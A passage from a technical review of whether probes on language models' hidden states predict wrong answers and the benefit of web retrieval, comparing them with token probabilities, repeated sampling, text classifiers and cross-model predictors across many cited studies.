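| Probability of the whole answer | 0.769 (2.5 s) | 0.703 (3.9 s) | 0.685 (25.1 s) |
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.751 (5.6 s) | 0.715 (12.9 s) | 0.655 (9.8 s) |
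| Similarity of sampled answers | 0.772 (142.3 s) | 0.687 (165.1 s) | 0.624 (170.3 s) |
| Asking whether a given answer is true | 0.652 (22.5 s) | 0.604 (22.1 s) | 0.652 (22.3 s) |

Seven of the eight answer-based methods that the team tested beat Internal Confidence on TriviaQA, and seven beat it on SciQ. On GSM8K, only the probability of the whole answer beat it, although the paper's text describes Internal Confidence as the best there. The times depend heavily on the software. Perplexity and whole-answer probability both need one generated answer, but one took more than twice as long as the other on TriviaQA and less than half as long on GSM8K. Even so, the difference between 0.2 seconds and more than two minutes is large enough to show that one method is clearly faster.

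Chen and colleagues also used Internal Confidence to decide when Phi 3.8B should receive web search results for TriviaQA questions. They plotted accuracy against the threshold and reported a point at which the system could skip some retrievals without losing accuracy. They did not compare Internal Confidence with random choice or another signal. For Phi on TriviaQA, the single P(Yes) had an AUROC of 0.649 and the weighted average 0.647, so combining layers and tokens probably did not contribute to any reduction in retrieval.

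### Readings before and after the answer

If the model has to write an answer anyway, a probe can also use the answer's hidden states. *Towards Fully Exploiting LLM Internal States to Enhance Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures what this adds in four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The probe is a small non-linear network that reads the middle layer, either at the last token of the question or averaged over the answer's tokens. The paper reports the share of questions on which the probe's prediction, known or unknown, matches whether the model answered correctly.

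The models correctly answered only 20% to 32% of the questions in Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so a probe that always predicted "unknown" would already score well. The first column of numbers below gives the score for always guessing each model's more common outcome. All figures are percentages averaged over the four models.

| Dataset | Fixed guess | Before the answer, 2,000 examples | After the answer, 2,000 examples | Before the answer, full training set | After the answer, full training set |
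|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.7 | 72.2 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| HotpotQA | 77.4 | 78.4 | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.5 |
| MMLU | 59.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 70.5 |

With 2,000 training examples, yes-or-no predictions based on the reading before the answer were only half a point better than the fixed guess on Natural Questions, but seven points better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The threshold may partly explain the Natural Questions result, because the model answered half of the 2,000 training examples correctly but got most of the test questions wrong. The full training sets have 7,000 to 10,000 examples, and the better results with them could come from a more realistic mix of right and wrong answers as well as from more data.

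On Natural Questions, the gap between the two readings grew from 1.3 to about 3 points with more training data, although Ni and colleagues conclude that it hardly changes. They also conclude that reasoning before answering can make the probe worse, and its score before the answer did fall on Natural Questions, from 72.2% to 65.5%. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, which lowered the fixed guess's score to 59.9%, so the probe's lead over it grew from half a point to 5.6 points.

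The team then combined hidden states with repeated questioning. The model proposes ten answers, the system turns them into four multiple-choice versions of the question, and the probe classifies each version. If the probe labels the original question "known" but all four versions "unknown", the system changes the original label to "unknown". For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, this raised the share of wrong answers that the probe caught from 86.7% to 91.5%, and overall agreement from 74.7% to 75.6%. It requires one long generation and four more answers per question. None of these experiments includes token probabilities or stated confidence, so they don't show whether the probe outperforms either.

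### The advantage of labelled data

A probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of graded answers, while a score such as token entropy needs none. One could object that any advantage the probe has over such scores comes from this labeled data.

The objection is strong for calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe's probabilities on forecasting questions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, while the model's stated probabilities were off by 9.3. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. A few hundred graded forecasts would be enough to learn to replace 93% with 70%. Corrections like this would make the stated probabilities much better calibrated without access to hidden states.

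Using labels to adjust a single score in this way doesn't improve its ranking of questions, because replacing every 93 with 70 and every 75 with 44 leaves their order unchanged. Moskvoretskii's team used labelled data for every estimate, but for most of them the labels only helped to set the cut-off, while training a probe uses labels to choose thousands of weights. A more equal comparison would train a classifier on many output-based scores at once. The closest thing in the 2025 comparison is a hybrid that combines all the individual estimates, including the hidden-state ones. It scored 50.4% on Natural Questions while searching for 65% of the questions, slightly worse on both measures than answer similarity alone.

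Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, compared a trained linear probe with scores that need no labels, using medical questions with a supplied answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of token entropy or agreement among three samples. But the probe only matched a score that also takes a single pass, the probability of "Yes" after a prompt asking whether the answer is correct. Because the probe learns from labels, it also depends on their source. Its AUROC fell by 0.12 on one other medical exam set and by 0.21 on another.

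The "Yes" probability is still not a reliable substitute. Asking a similar question about a given answer was the weakest method for Qwen 14B on TriviaQA in Chen's table, and it ranked second-worst for answer accuracy among the 27 estimates.

Labels seem to explain a good part of the probes' success. Internal Confidence, which uses hidden states without labels, reached 0.65 to 0.72 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.73 to 0.83 for the labelled trivia direction in *No Answer Needed*, though the models and grading differ. The probes' advantage can also shrink when a classifier is trained on the competing signals. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gave a classifier the length of a partial solution, its token probabilities and the difficulty of the question. Adding hidden states from early in the reasoning barely improved predictions across questions, although it helped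 to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Looped models reuse their layers several times, so these results may not hold for ordinary models.

### What each signal costs

A probe on the question needs one pass over the prompt, which the model makes anyway before answering. Internal Confidence needs an extra pass because its yes-or-no instruction comes before the question and changes the hidden states. Both are fast, since a model processes prompt tokens in parallel but generates new ones in sequence.

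Repeated sampling takes much more compute. Sampling twenty 50-token answers means generating 1,000 tokens before the system can decide whether to search. The table extends this example to a system that runs a search on 40% of questions, writes a new 50-token answer after each search, and otherwise keeps an answer it has already generated.

| Signal | Tokens generated before the decision | Average tokens generated in total |
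|---|---|---|
| Probe on the question | 0 | 50 |
| Token probabilities of one draft, or a probe on it | 50 | 70 |
| Agreement among twenty samples | 1,000 | 1,020 |

The probe on the question uses 970 fewer tokens per question than sampling, but only 20 fewer than token probabilities. A probe on a finished draft saves no tokens over token probabilities, so it is worth using only if it predicts better.

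The published counts of model calls omit some of this computation. In the comparison of 35 methods, answer similarity is listed at 1.6 calls per Natural Questions item, which is one call plus 0.58 for the searches and seems to leave out the additional samples. If the method draws ten more, the total is 11.6, not far from SeaKR's 14.6. The samples can run in parallel, however, and all 27 estimates took less than an hour on one GPU, compared with about six hours for SeaKR and 18 each for DRAGIN and FLARE.

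Whether sampling saves money depends on the price of a search. Anthropic charges one cent per search. At an illustrative $1 per million generated tokens, twenty samples totalling 1,000 tokens cost a tenth of a cent, so they recover their cost if they avoid one more search in every ten questions than a free signal would. At $10 per million, they cost as much as a search, and searching every time would be cheaper.

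The length of the answer matters just as much. If an answer takes five tokens, twenty samples take only 100, so repeated sampling, the more accurate signal, is practical. A probe on the question saves the most computation when the answer would be long, but in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments, such probes became less informative as the model reasoned for longer.

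## Whether a predicted error means that retrieval will help

Nearly all the probes described so far predict whether a closed-book answer will be wrong. Even Probing-RAG's labels record only whether an answer was correct. But the decision to search depends on whether retrieval would improve the answer, and it won't if the search fails to find the missing fact.

### Four outcomes and the gain rule

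Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once closed-book and once with retrieved passages, with these invented results:

| Closed-book answer | Answer with retrieval | Questions | Benefit of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 450 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | 250 | +1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 250 | 0 |

The next table compares five ways of deciding when to search.

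| Policy | Searches | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 500 |
| Always search | 1,000 | 700 |
| Perfect error predictor | 500 | 750 |
| Perfect benefit predictor | 250 | 750 |
| Imperfect error predictor | 450 | 665 |

Both perfect predictors reach the highest possible score, so the error predictor's only drawback is 250 wasted searches. At Anthropic's price of one cent per search, these would cost $2.50, plus the charge for processing the retrieved passages.

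The imperfect predictor catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 20% of the right answers. If its mistakes are unrelated to whether a search would help, retrieving for the flagged questions corrects 175 answers and spoils 10, which gives 35 fewer right answers than always retrieving. In this example, missing an error loses half a right answer on average and a needless search loses a tenth, so the predictor should trigger searches more readily. In Mallen's experiment with GPT-3, by contrast, retrieval corrected about 26% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 29% of the right ones.

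Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, write the decision as a rule:

retrieve if E[Y₁ − Y₀ | x] > λC

Y₁ and Y₀ are the quality of the answer with and without retrieval, x is what the system can observe beforehand, C is the cost of a search, and λ converts that cost into units of answer quality. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the expected gain is

(1 − p)·a − p·b

where p is the probability that the closed-book answer is right, a the chance that a search corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. In the example a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.6p. If searches were free, the system should search whenever p is below 0.83.

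The penalties for searching and for a wrong answer can change this threshold a lot. The earlier threshold of 0.6 assumed a penalty of 2 units for a search, a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer, and a search that always works (a = 1, b = 0). With the same penalties and the rates in this example, the gain has to exceed 2/5, and the threshold falls to 0.17.

If a and b were the same for every question, a good error predictor would also rank questions correctly by expected gain, because the gain falls as p rises. But a varies widely. Encyclopedias give Michael J. Fox's birthplace, but a minor official's may be missing from both the model and the documents. Suppose p is 0.2 and b is 0.1 for both questions, but a is 0.9 for Fox and 0.05 for the official. The expected gains are then 0.70 and 0.02.

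### Predicting the benefit itself

Sah's team measured how well a model's stated confidence predicts the benefit of retrieval. Their "probe" is a prompt, not a classifier on hidden states. It asks the model for a provisional answer and a confidence from 0 to 1, and the system searches if the confidence is below a threshold chosen for that model. The team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of six datasets, and measured benefit in F1.

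Retrieval improved the answer in 35.4% of the 8,837 cases with a usable confidence figure. Low confidence predicted these improvements with an AUROC of 0.628. Confidence had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the quality of the system's final answer for each model, but low confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.13 to 0.17 with the benefit from retrieval. Confidence is therefore a better predictor of how good the answer will be than of how much retrieval will improve it.

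The whole system had an average F1 of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for constant retrieval and 0.401 for no retrieval. Choosing the better of these two fixed policies for each question, with hindsight, would have scored 0.523. The system's lead over constant retrieval is weak evidence that selective searching helps. GPT-5.5 searched for every 2WikiMultihopQA question and still scored 0.015 higher than with constant retrieval, so that gain must have a cause other than the choice of questions, perhaps random variation between runs. Across the six datasets, GPT-5.5 searched for 98.5% of questions, yet its average lead over constant retrieval was 0.016, the same as for all three models together.

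Sah and colleagues also compared their system with a control that retrieved for the same number of questions, chosen at random, and scored 0.459. They acknowledge that this control reuses answers from the fixed policies and skips the confidence prompt, so it has the same weakness. Their system retrieved 20.4% fewer passages than constant retrieval but used 28.2% more tokens, because it makes an extra call to get a provisional answer. A hidden-state probe on the question would avoid that call.

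Training a predictor on benefit is the obvious alternative, and Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, try it. They define the gain as a ratio:

gain = log [(Q_with + ε) / (Q_without + ε)]

Q measures how well an answer matches the reference, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A rise in quality from 0.4 to 0.8 gives a gain of log 2, or about 0.69. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 gives the same gain, although an answer that scores 0.2 is still bad.

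With Falcon3-10B and a keyword-based search engine, the average gain was positive on all three datasets, but more than 30% of HotpotQA questions had a negative gain. Some of these may be right answers worded slightly differently, since Q is a continuous score. Predictors that use only the question's words and their frequency in the document collection were useless. This doesn't rule out a probe on the question, because none of those predictors uses the model's hidden states.

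The best predictor in Dado and colleagues' comparison is a fine-tuned text model that reads the question, the passages and the generated answer. A probe that reads the language model's hidden states before the model answers came substantially closer to that performance than methods that judge only the search results. This is fairly direct evidence that hidden states carry information about whether retrieval will help. But any predictor that needs the passages can run only after the search, so it can stop the model from using them but can't avoid the search itself.

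Each benefit label also requires a search and two answers, and it can change with a new search engine or document collection, while an error label stays valid as long as the model is unchanged. Informative cases may be rare, too. *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) sorts questions by the model's uncertainty and by whether retrieval corrects the answer, spoils it or leaves its correctness unchanged. For a Qwen2.5 model, typically only 6% to 17% of questions were ones where the model was uncertain and retrieval changed whether the answer was correct. At 10%, collecting 1,000 such cases would take 10,000 questions. The paper also describes a case that no error predictor based on uncertainty can catch, in which the model is confidently wrong and retrieval would have helped.

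A label from one search may be misleading when a system searches several times. For example, a page that names a film's director may not answer a question about the director's birthplace, but the next query depends on it. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted single documents that a search agent had read and replayed the rest of its run, to see whether the answer got worse, the next query found less evidence or the agent needed more turns. Over 23,322 observations, the rank correlation between this effect and a static score of the document's usefulness was close to zero (−0.026).

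### Comparing confidence with and without a passage

Applying an ordinary error probe twice can also give an estimate of retrieval's benefit. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) do this in CBDR (Confidence-Based Dynamic Retrieval), a system they describe in *Rethinking LLM Parametric Knowledge as Post-retrieval Confidence for Dynamic Retrieval and Reranking*. Their probe reads the middle layer just before the model's first answer token. They trained it on 1,000 Natural Questions items that the model answered correctly and 1,000 that it got wrong.

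The probe's confidence on the question alone decides whether to search. To judge a passage, the team puts it in the prompt and measures the change:

increase = confidence(question + passage) − confidence(question)

If the score is 0.35 with the question alone and 0.80 with a passage added, the difference is 0.45. If a passage lowers the score to 0.20, the difference is −0.15. Running the language model on every passage for every user would be slow, so these differences are used to train a separate reranker, a smaller model that sorts passages. For each training question, up to five passages with the largest increases serve as good examples, and up to five with the largest decreases serve as bad ones.

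The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

| System | Share of questions searched | One passage | Three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reranker | 100% | 61.5 | 62.2 |
| Trained reranker | 100% | 62.6 | 66.9 |
| Trained reranker, threshold 0.98 | 92.9% | 61.7 | 67.8 |
| Trained reranker, threshold 0.95 | 83.3% | 62.4 | 66.1 |

Training the reranker raised accuracy by 4.7 points with three passages, while skipping searches changed it by less than a point in either direction. As in SeaKR, hidden states helped more with choosing passages than with deciding when to search. The same reranker made almost no difference for Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, perhaps because it was trained on Llama's confidence.

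Jin and colleagues also report that the reranker put a good passage first 91.2% of the time after training, up from 86.0% before. They used the probe to label passages as good, so this increase mostly shows that the reranker learned to match the probe's labels. End-to-end accuracy is better evidence, because a passage can raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer. The probe was also trained on questions without passages, so its scores on longer prompts may be unreliable.

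Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, train a probe on prompts that already contain documents. The probe sorts the prompts into three classes: the documents support one answer, they don't contain an answer, or they contain conflicting answers. The team replaced the real names in 2,391 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions with fictitious ones, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They paired each question with three sets of five documents, one set for each class. The probe is a logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, at the layer that worked best on validation data.

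The probe's accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, where guessing would give 0.33. A classifier based on word frequencies scored only 0.356. Prompts that told the models to refuse or report a conflict mostly did little better than chance, though the best prompt for GPT-OSS-20B matched the probe at 0.82. The probe was less accurate when the question came before the documents or when there were more documents than in training. On RAGTruth, a more natural dataset, probes for four model families reached 0.84 to 0.92 without further training.

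The conflict class may be easier to detect than it looks. Huq and colleagues created each conflict by adding a copy of the right document with the answer changed, so a probe could rely partly on the two documents being nearly identical. Real sources that disagree rarely share their wording.

This probe assesses the passages and a closed-book probe assesses the model's memory, so a system could use both. If the passages contain no answer but the closed-book probe predicts a correct one, the model should probably answer from memory instead of refusing. That could preserve some of the 50 answers that retrieval makes wrong in the example, but it wouldn't reduce the number of searches.

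### Errors that more thinking can fix

A closed-book error doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, this corrected 46% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors on questions whose answers have at least two tokens. Some of the gain comes from the hint making answers easier to guess, since a model given "P" can guess "Paris" as an Olympic host city.

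They then tried a method that gives no hint. The model reasoned step by step 16 times, and the question counted as recoverable if at least one attempt was right. 59.3% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and 47.2% of the 70B model's were recoverable. This method uses the reference answer to find the successful attempt, so it shows that the model can reach the answer, not that it can tell which attempt is right. It also counts lucky guesses. If every question had the same 5.5% chance of success on each attempt, 16 attempts would succeed at least once on about 59% of them, and a majority vote would nearly always choose a wrong answer.

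So the 59.3% is an upper limit on what this amount of thinking could fix in practice. Even a much lower figure would matter for the gain rule, because Y₀ should be the best answer the model can give at a reasonable price without searching. A probe trained on short, immediate answers will trigger a search for some questions that a reasoning model could have answered without one. The search may still be cheaper, though, because sixteen attempts of up to 1,024 tokens each can use over 16,000 tokens, which would cost about 1.6 cents at the illustrative $1 per million, compared with one cent for a search. Sok and colleagues also suggest that retrieval could help a model choose among the answers it is considering.

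### Confident answers that are out of date

Some of the errors that retrieval can fix most easily involve facts that changed after training, and a model may give the old answer with full confidence. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and company owners. It counts a fact as drifted if the right answer changed between the model's training cutoff and April 2026. Asked who coaches PSG in 2026, Llama 2 answered Tuchel, who had left the club before the model's cutoff of September 2022. The right answer was Luis Enrique.

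A linear probe trained on drift labels, reading the first token of the answer, had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 on facts absent from its training data. Methods based on token entropy, semantic entropy or correctness scored 0.49 to 0.57 on the same task. A correctness score can sometimes detect drift, since one for Mistral 7B has an AUROC of 0.71 in a plot by Elbadry and colleagues. They therefore go too far in concluding that no method built on correctness or uncertainty can detect drift because the directions are nearly at right angles. Still, the scores of 0.49 to 0.57 are a good reason not to rely on an error probe for facts that change.

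The year in the question can make such a probe look better than it is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), text features alone identified questions about the period after training with 94% to 95% accuracy, and a hidden-state probe reached 98.2%. Elbadry's team therefore used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average, to the range given above. They also gave the same questions to pairs of models, one trained before the fact changed and one after. The older model had the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. The wording can't explain that difference, but it could arise if the probe had learned to recognise years after its own model's cutoff.

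A model has no information about changes that happened after its training, so the probe more likely detects how old the model's information is, or how often that kind of post gets a new holder. That may be enough for deciding when to retrieve. Elbadry's team report that using the drift signal to trigger searches gave accuracy comparable to using output uncertainty, with fewer searches. UAR's time-sensitivity classifier would trigger a search for every time-sensitive question, including those for which the model's information is still current.

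Changing facts also affect the training of ordinary error probes. Natural Questions was published in 2019, so if a model gives an answer that was right then but is now outdated, the grader marks it correct, and the probe learns that similar questions don't need a search.

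## Whether probes read the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A probe on the question can predict mistakes without detecting what a particular model has learned. Most models will get the birthplace of a minor official wrong, and anyone who notices that the question is obscure can predict the error. This may be why a text classifier usually beat the trivia direction on trivia questions in *No Answer Needed*. If a probe only registers difficulty, it will trigger retrieval on the same questions for every model, as a popularity rule does.

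### Shortcuts in the questions

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three features of a dataset that let a classifier predict errors from the question:

- **Incomplete reference answers.** If a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, "mathematics" counts as a mistake, and the classifier learns which kinds of question have such gaps.
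- **Topic.** In ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3 8B was right nearly always in some domains and hardly ever in others.
- **Format.** Guessing gets half of all two-way choices right but almost no open questions.

To measure the total effect, they trained a classifier to predict Llama's correctness from another model's embedding of the question (a list of numbers that represents the text). The embedding model has only 22.7 million parameters, so it can hold few facts. They compared the classifier's AUROC with that of a small non-linear probe on Llama's hidden states. To weaken the shortcuts, they removed two-way choices from some datasets and, for others, tested on domains absent from training.

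| Dataset and test | Probe on Llama 3 8B | Question text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, original | 0.806 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.10–0.12 |
| HotpotQA, no two-way choices | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.18 |
| Mintaka, original | 0.771 | 0.667 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, no two-way choices, new domains | 0.728 | 0.616 | 0.11 |
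| Explain (long answers), original | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new domains | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, a probe that scores 0.888 beats the text classifier by only 0.06. Both scores fall on new domains, but the text classifier's falls further, so the probe's lead doubles. Seo and colleagues conclude that the model's own contribution is larger once the shortcuts are gone. The results on ParaRel and HotpotQA support this, but the probe's lead hardly changes on Mintaka and halves on Explain. The paper also gives two different text classifier scores for the original HotpotQA questions.

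The difference probably overstates how much the probe detects about Llama's own knowledge, because an 8-billion-parameter model also captures the meaning of questions better than a tiny embedding model, and that alone could make difficulty easier to predict.

The probability of the answer's first token is less open to shortcuts, because a few probabilities can hardly encode a question's topic. Seo's group told Llama to answer in one word and averaged its highest first-token probabilities. This score had an AUROC of only 0.692 on the original ParaRel questions, but on new domains its AUROC was 0.731, higher than the probe's. Combining the score with the probe gave 0.761.

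### Text classifiers against hidden states

Cheng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of question text and hidden states in a retrieval system. As a baseline, they trained BERT, a small and older text model, to predict from the question whether Llama 2 knows the answer. On their known-or-unknown test, where guessing gives 50%, BERT was 70.3% accurate for the 7B model and 68.7% for the 13B model, compared with 72.3% and 73.8% for the hidden-state classifiers in their system, UAR. The question text alone was therefore enough for about 91% of the classifiers' gain over guessing for the 7B model and 79% for the 13B model.

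For the 13B model, hidden states give about 51 more correct decisions per 1,000 questions than BERT, which is enough to matter in a busy system. Cheng's team attributes this lead to the difference in knowledge between BERT and Llama. Llama may also be better at interpreting the questions, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that text embeddings predicted whether a language model would reply correctly better than the model's own hidden states did. In their method, PEEK, they show the model a true statement, such as "Garifuna is a population of Guatemala", and randomly ask either whether it is true or whether it is false. A linear classifier then learns to predict from the statement's embedding whether the model replies correctly. On facts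 from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the best embedding model predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B replied correctly with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for Llama's hidden states. On facts from YAGO, a similar database, the scores were 0.69 and 0.59.

PEEK is weaker evidence against probes than these numbers suggest. The embedding covers the whole fact, including the answer, while a system deciding whether to search has only the question. The hidden-state score of 0.61 is also well below the trivia direction's scores on TriviaQA, which suggests a weak baseline or a very different task. Finally, none of the embeddings predicted the replies of Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy on these true-or-false questions was close to random.

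PEEK doesn't need access to the model's activations, so it can be used on GPT-4o-mini, whose hidden states no one outside OpenAI can probe. It predicted GPT-4o-mini's replies on DBpedia facts with an AUROC of up to 0.86.

### Predicting another model's mistakes

A second large language model is a stronger control than a small text classifier, because it understands the question about as well as the model under study. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict, from an MMLU exam question alone, whether each of the two would answer it correctly. These are the AUROCs:

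| Model that answers | Qwen predicts | Llama predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes slightly better than Llama did. Its lead grew when the predictor also saw Llama's answer (0.875 against 0.788), probably because Qwen has learned more of the right answers. Without any fine-tuning, the newer Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of four other models with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84, while those models scored 0.59 to 0.72 when predicting their own. Xiao's group concludes that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

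The table is still consistent with a small advantage for self-prediction. Qwen is the better predictor in both rows, which hides any advantage Llama has in predicting itself, but averaging cancels this difference in skill. The two self-predictions average 0.755 and the two cross-predictions 0.7425, a lead of about 0.013 for self-prediction. The same calculation gives 0.009 for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. All three leads are positive, but with about 3,500 test questions, each could easily be due to chance.

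Xiao and colleagues also trained one Qwen3-8B on the answer records of eight models to predict whether a given answer to a question was correct. Its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's records. It also outperformed a predictor trained specifically for Phi-3-mini (0.876 to 0.853), although its own training data included no records from that model. Much of what a predictor can learn about one model's errors therefore applies to other models.

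All these predictors output their forecast as the probability of the word "yes". A hidden state could contain information that the model can't turn into that probability, so the study doesn't settle what a probe can read.

### Testing where models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, compare probes directly and argue that earlier comparisons could have hidden a real difference. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA without its documents) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained linear probes to predict its correctness from three sources:

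- the model's own hidden states;
- the hidden states of each of the other two models (external probes);
- the states of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an embedding model of similar size.

Every probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer. For factual questions, the label is whether the model's greedy answer of up to 32 tokens contains an accepted form of the right answer. For mathematics, the model can write up to 2,048 tokens of working.

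On the full test sets, own-model probes had only a small advantage over embedding probes on facts and none in mathematics. External probes did about as well as own-model probes for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's own probe led on facts, but Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best external source for the other models, which suggests that its representations are better in general.

The models also gave the same result, both right or both wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Such agreement can make a probe that detects only one model's knowledge appear to measure general question difficulty. Suppose models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, with both right on 400, both wrong on 400 and only one right on the remaining 200. A probe that perfectly detects whether B knows the answer, but nothing about A, will still predict A's result correctly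 on 800 questions, for an AUROC of 0.80.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes only on the 200 questions that just one of the two models, A or B, answered correctly. They trained the probes on all questions, because a probe retrained on only those 200 could detect whether B knows the answer, reverse the prediction, and score a perfect 1.0 without any information about A.

The next table gives the AUROC of the own-model probe minus that of the best external probe, averaged over layers. The results come from an extended test that adds the larger Qwen3-32B.

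| Model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

The own-model probe has a statistically significant lead on disagreements in all eight factual cases shown. On Mintaka, the leads range from 0 to 0.032, and only Llama's is significant. In the main test, which excluded Qwen3-32B, the lead was significant for all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and non-linear probes gave the same pattern. The own-model probe has no such advantage in mathematics. The GSM1K figures are noisy because its disagreement subsets contain only 142 to 216 questions.

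The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the own-model probe closes:

(AUROC_own − AUROC_external) / (1 − AUROC_external)

For Gemma on TriviaQA, the gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect AUROC, which implies that the external probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. The same calculation for the three smaller models gives own-model AUROCs of roughly 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements, compared with about 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. Using the best layer instead of averaging across layers raises the disagreement scores to only about 0.53 to 0.59. The model-specific signal is therefore real but so weak that a linear probe can barely tell which model is right when two differ on a fact.

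### Whether the disagreement subset is a fair test

Selecting questions on which models disagree can't by itself explain why own-model probes do better on factual questions, since Ashuach's team selected MATH questions in the same way and found no advantage. This result counts against the objection that hidden states for such questions favour own-model probes for some reason unrelated to private knowledge. The team also argues that although these questions are harder to predict than most, the extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas external probes are hurt more.

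But the selection does handicap external probes. In the example above, the probe that detects B's knowledge scores 0.80 on all questions but 0 on the disagreements. An own-model probe that registered only difficulty would score about 0.5 there and seem to have a large lead, even though it used no private information from A's hidden states. The result is still evidence that some models carry private information, because otherwise the selection would not handicap external probes. However, the size of the lead reflects both what A's hidden states reveal about A and what B's reveal about B.

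Grading errors are also concentrated in this subset. If two models give the same right answer in different words and the grader accepts only one, the question counts as a disagreement. Such errors make every probe look worse and could hide part of a real difference between probes.

### Depth and the words in the question

If the factual advantage comes from memory, it should appear only after the model has had a chance to recall something, and the results roughly fit this. On factual disagreements, the own-model probe's lead is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive at about layer 10 to 15, and grows towards the final layers. On MATH the lead stays near zero throughout, and on GSM1K the external probes lead at most depths. Ashuach's team connects the factual pattern with Chi and colleagues' finding that recall depends mainly on information moving from the subject to the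 answer in the middle layers. The evidence is correlational, but it is a practical reason to avoid early layers when looking for knowledge specific to one model.

Much of the overall signal comes from the names and nouns in a question. The team reduced each question to a sentence of the form "This text discusses X, Y, and Z" and trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. These probes kept 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 54% on Mintaka. Keeping 75% would lower an AUROC of 0.76 to about 0.70. On GSM1K, where the nouns reveal little about the calculation, the probes did no better than chance. Because these probes still use the model's hidden states, the test can't separate a name's general fame from this model's familiarity with it.

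### A text reader with the same tokens

When a probe uses part of an answer as well as the question, its control must use the same text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares a hidden-state probe with three text classifiers on synthetic logic problems, using the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before it has stated an answer. On the first set of problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.770 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa (a BERT-family text model), 0.641 for a word-frequency classifier and 0.552 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B.

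In the paper, hidden states have a clear advantage over the first two text readers but no clear advantage over DeBERTa. DeBERTa's score is also fragile, because it fell to 0.523 when the label came from the first final answer in the text instead of the last.

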